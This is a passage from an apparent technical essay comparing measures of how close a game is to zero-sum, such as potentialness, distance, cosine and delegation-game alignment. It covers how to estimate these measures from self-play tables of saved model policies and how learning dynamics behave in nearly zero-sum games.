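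Memory changes the game. If copies play repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, a copy's action can affect whether the other donates later, so the benefit from the other's donations is no longer nonstrategic. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two copies that share one table of estimates and remember only the last round. It proves that if the initial estimates are suitably optimistic, the copies can move from always defecting to a strategy called Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round, and defects otherwise.

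Pavlov can last only if players care enough about the future. A copy that defects against a cooperator gains once, and both copies defect in the next round. The discount factor, the weight on the next round's reward relative to the current one, must therefore exceed the gain from defecting divided by the loss from a round of mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. In the donation game this ratio is 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2/2 = 1, and no discount factor is greater than 1, so Pavlov cannot last there.

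### The running examples compared

The last two columns of the next table give the copies' combined reward in equilibrium and the highest combined reward they could get. Chicken has three equilibria, two of which have the same total.

| Game | Strategically zero-sum | Strictly competitive | Constant-sum | Equilibrium total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
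| Donation game, subtracting 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tripled matching pennies | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pennies with a bonus of 10 | Yes | No | No | 5 | 10 |
| Disguised rock-paper-scissors | Yes | No | No | 9.67 | 19 |
| Donation game | Yes | No | No | 0 | 4 |
| Donation game, subtracting 4 | Yes | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | No | No | No | 2 | 6 |
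| Chicken | No | No | No | 9 or 9.33 | 12 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, draw bonus 0.05 | No | No | No | 0.03 | 0.1 |

If the copies' payoffs have a constant sum, a joint gain is impossible in any of the three senses. A varying sum shows that the copies have a shared stake, but not that they must cooperate to benefit from it. In the donation game with 4 subtracted, the total ranges from −4 to 0, and the copies reach the best outcome when each follows its own incentives. Similarly, each copy can earn a bonus for correct formatting alone, so ordinary training is enough to obtain it even if the copies are opponents in every other respect.

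The best argument for the strategic test is that it tracks what per-seat training rewards. On average, the updates in Liu and colleagues' method and *GameSmith* don't respond to a benefit that one copy's action gives the other. The raw sum would show the same potential for cooperation in the donation game whether or not training could act on it. The defecting agents in Krueger and colleagues' basic experiment and the greedy language models in Piche and colleagues' experiment behaved as their own incentives would predict.

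However, the strategic test misses the benefits that someone choosing a whole policy would pursue. In many training pipelines, per-seat updates are only one part of the process. If engineers choose between training runs or saved versions of a model by average self-play reward, they favour versions whose copies help each other. This selection pressure may be weak when engineers choose once among a few versions, because they can only pick from behaviour that training has already produced. It is stronger when selection is frequent and draws on a large population, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where the agents learned to cooperate without any change to the rewards.

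## How can one measure how close a training game is to zero-sum?

The tests so far give only a yes or no answer, and a payoff table estimated from sampled play will almost never pass one. For such tables we need a number that shows how close the game is to zero-sum. There are several candidates, but they measure different things, and a game can be close to zero-sum by one of them even though its players could gain a good deal together.

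### Potentialness

Bichler and colleagues start from the flow of a game, which records what each player would gain by each change of action. They split it into its potential and harmonic parts and compare the lengths of the two:

potentialness = ‖potential flow‖ / (‖potential flow‖ + ‖harmonic flow‖)

The length of a flow is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic game. Because the formula uses lengths rather than squared lengths, a small component counts for more than its share of the sum of squares. For example, a potential component that makes up 1% of the sum of squares gives a potentialness of about 0.09.

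Adding nonstrategic terms to a game does not change its potentialness, and neither does multiplying both players' payoffs by the same number. Multiplying only one player's payoffs does change it. For example, tripling the column player's payoffs in matching pennies raises potentialness from 0 to 1/3, because the harmonic component is then twice as long as the potential component.

A game devised by Lloyd Shapley lies between the extremes, with a potentialness of just over a third. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets 1 if the numbers match, the column player gets 1 if its number is one higher than the row player's (with 1 following 3), and all other payoffs are 0.

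Intermediate values of potentialness are easier to judge by comparison with random games. A typical random 2×2 game has a potentialness of roughly 0.6, a large random two-player game has about 0.5, and a random game with ten players and two actions each has about a third. So a potentialness of 0.5 does not indicate that a game is half cooperative.

If the actions are points on a scale, the choice of points has little effect on potentialness. As Bichler and colleagues divided the range of possible bids into finer steps in several kinds of auction, potentialness settled at one value. They also found that first-price and second-price auctions have the same harmonic component. Changing what the winner pays affects only the other two.

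Bichler and colleagues designed potentialness to predict whether learning algorithms converge. It is less useful for judging how close a game is to zero-sum. Subtracting 2 from a player's payoff whenever the other player donates makes the donation game exactly zero-sum, but its potentialness is 1 both before and after the change.

### Distance to the nearest zero-sum game

Maximum pairwise difference is a distance between two games that have the same players and actions. For every change of action that a player could make, we compare the player's gain in one game with the gain in the other. The distance is the largest difference we find:

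distance = max |gain in the first game − gain in the second game|

Hussain and colleagues include changes between mixed strategies, but this doesn't alter the result, because the largest difference always occurs at a change between pure actions. The distance is 0 if the games differ only in nonstrategic terms. It has no upper limit, and it doubles if we double every payoff in both games, so it means little unless we know how large the payoffs are.

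At an equilibrium of the first game, no player can gain by switching strategies. If the distance to the second game is δ, the gain from any switch is at most δ higher there, so no player could gain more than δ by switching away from the same equilibrium strategies.

Hussain and colleagues also use it to describe exploration. Many learning algorithms deliberately randomise, and we can treat this as a bonus for randomising added to the payoffs. The researchers prove that the bonus moves the game by at most T ln n for a learner with exploration rate T and n actions. With three actions and a rate of 0.1, this limit is about 0.11, so exploration can distort incentives about as much as a small change in the rewards.

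To measure how close a game is to zero-sum, we look for the smallest distance to any zero-sum equivalent game. With two actions per player there is a simple formula:

smallest distance = |d_A + d_B| / 4

Here d_A and d_B are the players' values of d, which must sum to zero in a game equivalent to a zero-sum game. Each d is the difference between two gains, so changing every gain by δ can change each d by up to 2δ and their sum by up to 4δ. The donation game is at distance 0, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is at 0.5, and the tripled pennies are at 2. The last distance is due only to scale, since dividing the column player's payoffs by 3 reduces it to 0.

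Minimising changes in raw payoffs instead of gains can produce a bad match. Take matching pennies with a bonus of 10 for the row player whenever the column player shows Heads. The zero-sum game with the smallest squared changes in payoffs gives the row player (A − B)/2:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 6, −6 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | 4, −4 | 1, −1 |

The column player now prefers Tails whatever the row player does. This game is at distance 5 from the original, whereas ordinary matching pennies is at distance 0. We therefore have to remove nonstrategic terms before looking for the nearest game.

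With three or more players, zero-sum equivalence is too weak a benchmark. Even a game between two drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road meets it once we add a bystander. Hussain and colleagues instead use network zero-sum games and find the nearest one by quadratic optimisation, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. If each driver gets 1 for matching, the distance from the drivers' game to the nearest network zero-sum game is 1. The game in which every payoff is zero is as close as any other network zero-sum game, which is sensible for two players with identical interests.

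### The angle between the interaction parts

Moulin and Vial's test suggests a measure that separate rescaling doesn't affect. If we treat the interaction parts Ā and B̄ as two long lists of numbers, a game with interaction passes the test when the lists point in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = Σ Ā_ij B̄_ij / √(Σ Ā_ij² × Σ B̄_ij²)

The cosine between the two players' interaction parts is −1 if the game is strategically zero-sum. It is +1 if one interaction part is a positive multiple of the other, which makes the game a weighted potential game. In such a game, each player's gain from changing action equals the change in one shared function times a positive number that may differ between players. In Shapley's game the cosine is −0.5. Nonstrategic terms and a player's general preferences for their own actions don't affect the cosine.

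The cosine has two limitations. In a 2×2 game each interaction part is a single number, so the cosine can only be −1 or +1 and adds nothing to the original test. It is also undefined if either player's interaction part is zero, as in the donation game, and unstable if either is small. In that game, raising both players' payoffs for mutual donation from 2 to 2.01 makes the cosine +1, while raising one to 2.01 and lowering the other to 1.99 makes it −1.

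We therefore need to measure the amount of interaction before its direction. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) calls a zero-sum game trivial if each payoff is the sum of a term for its row and a term for its column, and measures how far other games are from being trivial. We can subtract the row and column terms that leave the smallest range between the highest and lowest remaining entries, and use that range as the distance. If the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the distance is at most 2, which is its value for matching pennies.

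*Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* uses a measure closely related to the cosine, a parameter κ that sets the correlation between the two players' payoffs in each cell of a random table. At −1 the game is zero-sum, at 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at +1 both players always get the same payoff. In a large random table, this correlation is nearly the same as the cosine because the row and column averages are small. In a designed game the two can be very different. For example, pennies with the bonus of 10 has a payoff correlation of about −0.2 but a cosine of −1.

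Social psychologists describe relationships in similar terms. Kelley, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *Entry #3*, use "joint control" for the effect of two people's choices in combination, and call it corresponding if both people benefit from coordinating. An older Index of Correspondence measures how far two people's outcomes agree. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, calculated it for 32 couples from their ratings of activities such as cleaning the apartment or going to a film.

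The next table shows which changes to a game affect each measure. One of the measures is the index by Demuynck and colleagues, which is the zero-sum share of the variation in payoffs.

| Measure | Range | Add nonstrategic terms | Triple one player's payoffs | Triple both players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potentialness | 0 to 1 | Same | Changes | Same |
| Distance to nearest zero-sum equivalent game | 0 upwards | Same | Changes | Triples |
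| Cosine | −1 to 1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Zero-sum share of variation | 0 to 1 | Changes | Changes | Same |

### A tiny share and a larger stake

Rock-paper-scissors with a bonus e for each player after a draw shows how misleading a share can be. After we remove row and column averages, each player's payoffs consist of ordinary rock-paper-scissors plus a common-interest part of 2e/3 for a draw and −e/3 otherwise. The squares of the first add up to 6. The squares of the second add up to 3 × 4e²/9 + 6 × e²/9 = 2e². The common-interest share is therefore

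2e² / (6 + 2e²) = e² / (3 + e²)

With e = 0.1, this is 0.01/3.01, or about 0.3%, so by this measure the game is 99.7% zero-sum. But copies that always match get 0.1 each, compared with 0.033 in equilibrium. Each gains 2e/3, or about 0.067, which is nearly 7% of what a player wins by beating the other.

The share shrinks with the square of e, while the gain shrinks in proportion to e:

| Draw bonus e | Common-interest share | Potentialness | Angle short of 180° | Gain per copy from always drawing |
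|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.10 | 13° | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 0.055 | 6.6° | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.083% | 0.028 | 3.3° | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033% | 0.006 | 0.7° | 0.007 |

Potentialness and the angle in degrees roughly halve when the bonus is halved, because neither involves squares. The cosine, like the share, barely registers a small bonus. At e = 0.1 it is −0.993, which most people would round to −1. The smallest distance to a zero-sum equivalent game is exactly e.

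The share, the potentialness, the distance and the angle are the same for a drawing bonus as for a penalty of the same size. If a draw subtracts 0.1 from each player's payoff, the copies do best by never drawing. They then average 0 instead of −0.033, so each gains 0.033, half as much as with the bonus.

A stake of this kind can arise without an explicit reward for draws. *Decompositions of two player games* considers rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets b and the loser loses a, and notes that it is equivalent to the ordinary game only if a = b. Suppose a designer sets b = 1 and a = 1.2, so that the loser loses slightly more than the winner gets. Players who choose at random then average −0.067, while players who always draw get 0. As before, the common-interest share is about 0.3% and the gain per copy is 0.067.

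The remedy is to report the largest joint gain next to any share. If copies can reach any outcome, this gain is half the difference between the highest entry of A + B and the total in the best equilibrium. If they can only follow plans that each would accept out of self-interest, linear programming finds the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward, because the conditions for accepting a plan are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes.

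| Game | Potentialness | Distance | Cosine | Gain per copy, accepted plan | Gain per copy, any joint play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies with a bonus of 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tripled matching pennies | 0.33 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Donation game | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
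| Chicken | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Shapley's game | 0.37 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, draw bonus 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.1 | −0.993 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Copies playing matching pennies with the bonus have more to gain than any other pair in the table. But the first three measures ignore nonstrategic terms, so they give this game the same score as ordinary matching pennies. The gain from an accepted plan is also the same in both games. An engineer who selects whole policies by their average reward therefore needs the last column.

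### Measures that depend on behaviour

How well one player serves another's interests depends on the players' strategies as well as on the payoff table, so some measures of alignment take strategies as an input.

The simplest candidate is the correlation between the players' payoffs. When payoffs vary, it is −1 in every constant-sum game and +1 if the players always receive equal payoffs. Like the zero-sum share of the variation, it usually weights every cell equally, so adding the Quit action to matching pennies raises it from −1 to 0.94. If we weight outcomes by how often they occur, the correlation is undefined once each player settles on a single action, because the payoffs no longer vary.

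The correlation is also the same for both players, and alignment need not be. If one player donates and the other keeps, the first is helping the second and getting nothing back. A one-sided measure handles this better. Fix the strategy of player A, and find the lowest and highest average payoffs that player B could give A by changing B's own strategy. Then

alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

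B's alignment with A is 0 if B does the worst possible thing for A and 1 if B does the best. In the donation game, a player who always keeps has an alignment of 0 with the other, and one who always donates has an alignment of 1. The formula doesn't include B's own payoffs, so B could be perfectly aligned with A even in a zero-sum game by choosing to lose.

Terms that depend only on A's action cancel out of the formula, while those that depend only on B's action remain. The remaining terms are the nonstrategic part of A's payoff that the strategic measures leave out. The one-sided measure therefore captures the benefit of a donation, but only if B donates.

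For the measure to describe incentives, we have to assume something about B, for example that B plays an equilibrium strategy. This doesn't work in matching pennies, because A shows each side half the time in equilibrium, so B can't affect A's average payoff and the formula becomes 0/0. We can avoid the problem by letting B choose after seeing A's strategy. B's best response then gives an alignment of 0 in zero-sum games and 1 in common-interest games, except where B can't affect A's payoff.

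That version does not capture the players' interest in drawing. If A always plays Rock in the game with a draw bonus of 0.1, B's best response is Paper, which gives A the worst possible payoff, for an alignment of 0. If both copies have instead learned to always play Rock, B's play gives A a payoff of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, for an alignment of 0.55. The score for the same game can therefore depend on what the copies have learned.

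A third approach compares the total reward with two limits. The lower limit is the smallest total in the table. The upper limit is what the players would get if each could have their own favourite outcome at the same time:

score = (actual total − lowest total) / (sum of the players' highest payoffs − lowest total)

In the donation game, each player's highest payoff is 3, so the upper limit on their combined payoff is 6. Mutual donation scores 4/6 and mutual keeping scores 0. No outcome can score 1, because a player gets 3 only by keeping while the other donates. In rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus of 0.1, equilibrium play scores 0.033 and constant drawing scores 0.1. Unlike a share of squared payoffs, these scores shrink in proportion to the bonus. But they depend on the relative scale of the two players' payoffs, and a single extreme payoff can change them greatly even if nobody reaches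 it.

### Alignment and capability in delegation games

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) develop a fuller set of measures for games in which machines act on behalf of people. Each person, or principal, has one machine agent. The agents play a game whose outcome determines the payoffs of both agents and principals. In one example, two self-driving cars choose routes for their passengers, but the cars' objectives may differ from the passengers'.

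They separate what the players want from how well they pursue it, both individually and as a group:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with those of its principal, after removing differences of scale and constant shifts. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is the fraction of its attainable range that an agent secures, given what the others do. An agent that best-responds has a capability of 1.
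- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to their combined welfare, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more.
- Collective capability is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible welfare that the agents manage to close, if each best-responds when acting individually.

Collective alignment is the one that bears on zero-sum games. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues remove each player's average payoff and measure lengths as the square root of a sum of squares. For two players whose payoffs vary equally, their formula then reduces to

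collective alignment = 1 − √((1 − r)/2)

where r is the correlation between the players' payoffs. The quantity under the root is the zero-sum share of the variation. Collective alignment is 0 in matching pennies and about 0.11 in the donation game. For the draw-bonus game with e = 0.1, it is only 0.0017, so it understates the copies' stake even more than the common-interest share does.

The measure does limit something useful. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

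ideal welfare − best achievable welfare ≤ K × (average size of the players' preferences) × (1 − collective alignment)

Welfare is the players' average payoff, and ideal welfare is what it would be if everyone got their favourite outcome at once. The size of a player's preferences is the length of their payoffs after subtracting the average. K depends on how we measure length, and is 1 when length is the square root of the sum of squares. In the donation game, ideal welfare is 3 and the best achievable is 2, so the gap is 1, while the bound is 2.8.

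The bound applies to what players can achieve and is a poor guide to what self-interested players will achieve. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games in which collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of actions grows, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all of the available welfare. Individual incentives can therefore lead to a bad outcome even when preferences are nearly identical. Collective capability measures how well the players actually do. In the donation game, agents that average a payoff of 1 each have closed half the gap between mutual keeping, which gives each 0, and mutual donation, which gives each 2.

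Another theorem bounds how far the principals' welfare falls short of the best achievable. The bound adds up the losses from agents wanting something different from their principals, from agents choosing badly as individuals or failing to cooperate, and from a mismatch of scale. The last loss can occur even if the agents are perfectly capable and each has exactly its principal's preferences.

Suppose the principals' payoffs are those of the tripled pennies, but the agents' are those of ordinary matching pennies. Each agent ranks all strategies as its principal does, so individual alignment is perfect. But the agents' payoffs always sum to 0, so they have no collective reason to prefer one outcome to another, whereas the principals' average payoff is 1 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Normalising each seat's rewards separately during training creates the same mismatch.

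Sourbut and colleagues tested the bounds on random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern was similar across games with 10 to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser as the games grew. Random games have no particular structure, so these results are better evidence that the measures behave sensibly than that alignment would also matter more than capability in a designed training game.

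### Estimating the numbers from play

A language model's actions are whole texts, which are too numerous to list in a payoff table. Researchers usually use an empirical game instead, a table with one row and one column for each of a set of saved policies, such as copies of the model from different stages of training. Every policy plays every other many times in both seats, and each cell records the average reward for each seat.

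Some of these quantities are hard to estimate from an incomplete table. Sourbut and colleagues also studied what one can infer from a sample of outcomes with known payoffs, using 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. They could estimate alignment fairly easily by applying the formulas to the outcomes they had seen. Capability was much harder to estimate because it depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't. Even with observations of the agents acting both alone and together, their method yields only upper limits. Interaction parts raise a similar difficulty because ordinary self-play fills in only the diagonal of the table, which isn't enough to compute row and column averages.

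Once the table is full, we can compute the interaction parts and whichever measures we want. But each entry is an average over a limited number of games, so it contains some random error. In a sum of squares these errors don't cancel, because a squared error is positive whichever direction it went. Suppose the average of the two seats' rewards has a variance of s² from one game to the next, and each cell of an m×n table contains N games. Noise then adds, on average,

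(m − 1)(n − 1)s² / N

to the sum of squares for each player's common-interest part.

For the draw-bonus game with e = 0.1, the true sum is 2e² = 0.02. If the average reward varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because of unrelated bonuses, sampling noise adds 4 × 0.25/100 = 0.01 on average with 100 games per cell, which makes the estimate 50% too high. With 25 games per cell, the estimate is on average three times the true value. We can estimate the variance s² from the games themselves and subtract the noise term. Alternatively, we can divide the games into two halves, build a table from each, and multiply matching entries instead of squaring the entries of a single table. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average zero. If the result is close to zero or negative, the data don't show a common interest distinguishable from noise.

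Noise can also bias the cosine. Luck in a competitive game tends to help one seat at the other's expense, so the errors in the two players' payoffs are negatively correlated. If the policies hardly interact, this luck is most of what remains after removing the averages, and the cosine comes out near −1, making the game look strategically zero-sum whatever its incentives are. All three sums in the formula need the correction, and the cosine isn't worth reporting if either corrected interaction part is close to zero.

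The estimate of the largest joint gain has a different bias. It is too high on average, because the highest of many noisy entries is likely to be one that noise raised. We should choose the best pair of policies using half the games and measure its reward using the other half.

### Which policies the table includes

No correction can make up for a policy that is missing from the table. Suppose the draw-bonus game's table contains only two policies, one that always plays Rock and one that always plays Paper:

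| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | e, e | −1, 1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | e, e |

Both players have d = 2e, so the cosine is +1 and the potentialness is 1. When e = 0.1, adding a policy that always plays Scissors changes the cosine to −0.993 and the potentialness to 0.055, because the cyclic conflict appears only when all three actions are present. The distance to the nearest zero-sum equivalent game is e in both cases, so it is more stable here than the other two measures.

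Randomised policies can hide a stake in the same way. Suppose each of three saved policies plays a favourite action 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. Against a copy of itself, each policy averages e × (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.34e, compared with e/3 for uniform play. At e = 0.1, the gain over uniform play is about 0.0007, a hundredth of what two copies would gain by always drawing. If training has stayed close to equilibrium, the stake is almost impossible to see in the saved policies.

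If we measure from the true equilibrium, the measured gain is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on what the copies could achieve. To raise this bound, an engineer can add policies trained on the sum of both seats' rewards, which are more likely to find joint gains if any exist. Anyone who publishes a figure should also list the policies used and how many came from each stage of training, because ten nearly identical late versions of a model would count ten times in every average.

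### Skill and cycles within a zero-sum game

People who compare game-playing programs often split a table of results in another way, which is easy to confuse with a split into cooperation and conflict. Let W_ij be policy i's average winnings against policy j, in a symmetric zero-sum game where W_ji = −W_ij. If r_i is the average of row i, then

W_ij = (r_i − r_j) + C_ij

The ratings r measure general skill. The remainder C contains cycles, in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

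If the second version of a model beats the first by 0.2 on average, the third beats the second by 0.2, and the third beats the first by 0.4, then C is zero and differences in skill explain all the payoffs. If the three policies are instead Rock, Paper and Scissors, all the ratings are zero and only cycles remain. Both payoff tables are exactly zero-sum, but the first has a potentialness of 1 and the second 0. This is because a difference in skill makes a player prefer some of its own actions whatever the opponent plays, and such preferences belong to the potential component. High potentialness in a set of saved models may therefore mean only that some are stronger than others.

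Tables of win rates can also hide a common interest. If we record a draw as half a win for each side, the two win rates always add up to 1. Rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus then produces the same table as the ordinary game, whatever the size of the bonus. To detect the common interest, we have to record the reward each side received in training.

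## What carries over from zero-sum games to nearly zero-sum ones?

An engineer whose training game is close to zero-sum can use some of the known results about zero-sum games. These results still hold after a small change in the payoffs, but they mostly limit how much each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

### Equilibria under small changes

Suppose two games have the same actions, and no payoff differs between them by more than ε. At an equilibrium of the first game, no player gains by switching strategies. In the second game, the payoff after a switch can be up to ε higher and the payoff before it up to ε lower, so a switch gains at most 2ε. This makes the first game's equilibrium a 2ε-equilibrium of the second. If the distance between the games is measured by maximum pairwise difference, which compares gains instead of payoffs, a switch gains at most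 that distance, δ.

If every payoff is within ε of the corresponding payoff in some zero-sum game, the players' total is always between −2ε and 2ε, so no change of joint play can raise the average payoff per player by more than 2ε. A small distance in gains sets no such limit. The donation game, for example, is at distance 0 in gains from a zero-sum game however large the benefit b is.

The equilibrium itself can also move a long way, as in an example from Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, where θ is a small number:

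| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If θ = 0.01, the only equilibrium is Bottom-Right, which pays the column player 2. If θ = −0.01, the row player would rather switch away from Bottom-Right. In the new equilibrium, the row player chooses Top two thirds of the time and the column player chooses Left about 1% of the time. A change of 0.02 in the row player's payoff thus lowers the column player's average payoff from 2 to 2/3.

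Both versions pass Moulin and Vial's test, since the values of d are about −1 and exactly 3. In a zero-sum game, changing the payoffs by at most 0.02 can't move a player's equilibrium payoff by more than 0.02. This bound can fail in strategically zero-sum games, because nonstrategic terms can let a small shift in one player's behaviour greatly lower the other's payoff.

Learning changes just as abruptly. If the players take turns switching to a better action, they stop at Bottom-Right in the first version and cycle through all four cells in the second. Bottom-Right is still almost an equilibrium in the second version, because the row player gains only 0.01 by leaving it, so players who ignored gains that small would stay there.

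### Q-learning near a zero-sum game

Learners that explore are less sensitive to such changes. Hussain and colleagues study a smooth form of Q-learning. If a player's running estimate of the reward from action i is Q_i, the player chooses that action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q_i / T)

The player nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate when the exploration rate T is low, and picks all actions about equally often when T is high. The process comes to rest only at a quantal response equilibrium, where each player's probabilities follow this formula given what the others do. As T approaches zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

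In a network zero-sum game, this kind of learning always settles at a single quantal response equilibrium p. Hussain and colleagues ask what happens in a game at distance δ from it. They measure how far the current strategies x are from p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p_i ln(p_i/x_i) over all actions and players and is zero only when x = p. With N players and a lowest exploration rate of T_min, they prove that in the long run

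divergence ≤ Nδ / T_min

In the proof, exploration pulls each player towards p, and the pull grows with the divergence and with T. The difference between the games can push each player away from p at a rate of at most δ. The zero-sum interactions cancel, because whatever moves one player away from p moves the others closer. Once the divergence exceeds the limit, the pull is stronger than the push, so the divergence falls.

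Rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus of 0.01 is at distance 0.01 from the ordinary game, whose quantal response equilibrium is uniform play. With two players and T = 0.1, the limit is 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2, which allows one player to choose Rock 64% of the time while the other plays uniformly. With a bonus of 0.1, the limit is 2, which rules out very little because it allows Rock 98% of the time. Raising T to 1 lowers the limit to 0.2 again, but in most games it also moves p further from a Nash equilibrium and closer to random play.

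The actual behaviour in this game is easy to work out near uniform play. If both players lean towards the same action at the same time, a draw bonus of e makes the deviation grow at a rate of

e/3 − T

If the players lean in opposite directions, the deviation always shrinks. With e = 0.1, any exploration rate above about 0.033 therefore returns them to uniform play after a small disturbance, and their behaviour doesn't show what they could gain by always drawing. At lower rates, they drift away from uniform play and draw more often. So whether learning reveals the shared interest depends on the algorithm's exploration rate, even though the payoffs are the same.

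### Experiments with nearby games

The theorem confines the players' strategies to a region but doesn't imply that they settle. Hussain and colleagues tested it on a chain of three players with two actions each, using T = 0.75. They changed the payoffs of a zero-sum game to produce five nearby games. Learning settled in all five, and it settled further from the original equilibrium in games that were further from the zero-sum game. When they added fresh noise to the payoffs every 50 steps, the strategies never settled but stayed near the equilibrium. In 100 games close to a ten-player zero-sum network game, the strategies were also within a limited region around the equilibrium after a million steps.

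Their last experiment begins with a three-player conflict that wasn't built to be close to zero-sum. They find a zero-sum game to compare it with by minimising the sum of squared changes in the payoffs, while requiring that each pair's payoffs have a constant sum and that those constants add up to zero. The resulting game is at a distance of at most 7.2 from the original, so the theorem limits the divergence to 21.6/T. When the exploration rate T is low, this bound allows almost any behaviour. In the simulations, the strategies kept moving when T was low and stayed closer to the equilibrium when it was higher.

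Much of that distance arises because the method counts nonstrategic terms as differences. On each link of this network, the two players' values of d are −5.6 and 4.8. These nearly cancel, so changing the gains on each link by 0.2 is enough to make the game zero-sum equivalent. Each player has two links, so the distance is at most 0.4 and the limit is 1.2/T. We can use this smaller figure because a nonstrategic term raises all of a player's estimates equally, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

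### Players who learn in different ways

Hussain and colleagues assume that all players use the same learning method, though their exploration rates can differ. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) lets two players differ in how fast they learn, how much they explore and whether they see each other's actions. For example, one might use fictitious play while the other uses Q-learning.

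Their bound for a repeated game that is nearly zero-sum depends on M, the largest absolute value of any entry of A + B. If the players learn at the same speed and don't explore, the payoff their average strategies would earn against each other ends up at most 2M above and at most 4M below the amount that a player can guarantee. For rock-paper-scissors with a draw bonus of 0.05, M is 0.1, so the limits are 0.2 above and 0.4 below.

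This bound uses the raw sum, so a large nonstrategic bonus makes it useless unless we remove the bonus first. It also assumes that each player draws from their average strategy independently. The players' actual earnings can be higher if their choices were correlated from round to round.

Arslantas and colleagues need the nearly zero-sum case to analyse stochastic games, in which the players' actions also determine which game they play next. While the players are learning, their estimates of what later games are worth may not add up to zero, so the current game can look slightly different from a zero-sum one. The paper's theorem for stochastic games covers only those that are exactly zero-sum, and only when the players care little about the future. If both learn at the same speed, the discount factor must be below 1/2, so a reward in the next round counts for less than half as much as one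 now. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a long dialogue in which only the final result matters, which needs a much higher discount factor.

### Circling and chaos in exactly zero-sum games

Even in exactly zero-sum games, many learning methods never settle. Under exponential weights, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total payoff so far. If players of matching pennies do this in continuous time, showing Heads with probabilities p and q, the product

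p(1 − p) q(1 − q)

never changes. Starting from p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, each player's probability of Heads swings between 20% and 80% forever.

Legacci and colleagues prove that every harmonic game, as Candogan and colleagues originally defined the term, has such a conserved quantity. From almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began, a property called Poincaré recurrence. In the smallest games, such as those with two players and two actions each, the motion repeats exactly. In their simulations, recurrence broke down as they mixed more of a potential game into a harmonic one.

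Legacci and colleagues extend the result to weighted harmonic games and to a broad family of no-regret learning methods that includes exponential weights. When players update in separate steps instead of continuously, the standard version of these methods can do worse, trapping them in a permanent cycle of best responses. But if each player adds a step that anticipates the next payoffs, play converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point.

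Learning can also be chaotic in games that are exactly zero-sum. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) tracks the volume of a small set of starting points as the players learn. If the volume grows exponentially, tiny differences such as rounding errors eventually become large. Cheung and Piliouras had already shown that the volume of a set of accumulated payoffs grows this way in zero-sum games when the players use multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version of exponential weights.

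Cheung and Tao apply the split into common-interest and zero-sum parts to multiplicative weights. The zero-sum part makes the cloud of starting points expand, the common-interest part makes it shrink, and the two effects add up. Terms that depend only on the row or only on the column have no effect. For small steps near uniform play, the cloud therefore expands exactly when the cosine between the players' interaction parts is negative. Multiplicative weights is chaotic wherever the zero-sum part dominates strongly enough, and such games make up a positive share of all two-player games. A variant that uses a prediction of the next payoffs does the opposite, converging in zero-sum games and behaving chaotically in common-interest ones.

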